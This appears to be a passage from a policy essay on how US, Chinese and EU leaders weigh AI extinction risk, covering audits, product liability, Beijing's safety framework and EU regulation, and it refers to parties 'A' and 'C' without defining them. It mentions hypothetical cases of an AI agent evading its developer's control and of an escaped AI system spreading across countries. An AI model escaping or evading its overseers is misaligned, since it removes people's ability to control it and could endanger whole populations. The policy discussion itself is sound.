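The entries for evidence are based on news reports of what Trump, Vance, Xi and von der Leyen said publicly in the autumn. Any of them could fill the gap with a single page stating what evidence would change their position. Vance could say, for instance, that he would reconsider if an agent evaded its developer's control for a month outside a test. Von der Leyen could say how long a period without such incidents would lead her to relax European rules.

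Washington's auditors will check whether a company's controls work as intended. That is useful to C, but it won't test the claim that extinction is a hoax, because an auditor can find that the controls work without asking whether the danger is real. Vance's preference for product liability has a similar limit. Liability gives a company good reason to prevent a hacking incident that would cost it a billion dollars. It gives much less reason to prevent a disaster whose damages would exceed the company's whole value, and victims of extinction could not sue.

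Beijing is closer to A in what it says than in what it has disclosed. In a 2024 safety framework, a Chinese standards committee listed machines that seek power over people among the dangers of AI, and Xi speaks of keeping AI under human control. But he has not published an assessment of China's largest AI projects, and his government tells its people that AI is a field of national rivalry. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called it "the main battleground for global technological competition", according to NDTV.

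The EU has gone furthest in regulating AI by law, and it gave up the least to do so, since European companies train few of the most capable models. Its rules give C some protection because American companies that sell in Europe have to follow them. But C's government still learns nothing directly and is not part of the channel between Washington and Beijing, although an AI system that escaped from either country could reach C's country within hours.

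Trump's refusal may not last as long as a treaty would have to. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and the accord's signatories have accepted in writing that its steps might become law. The Super Intelligence Force could meet much of the US government's obligation in its February report by stating which of the administration's reasons for refusal it relies on, giving a range for the danger, even a very low one, and naming the incidents that would raise that range.
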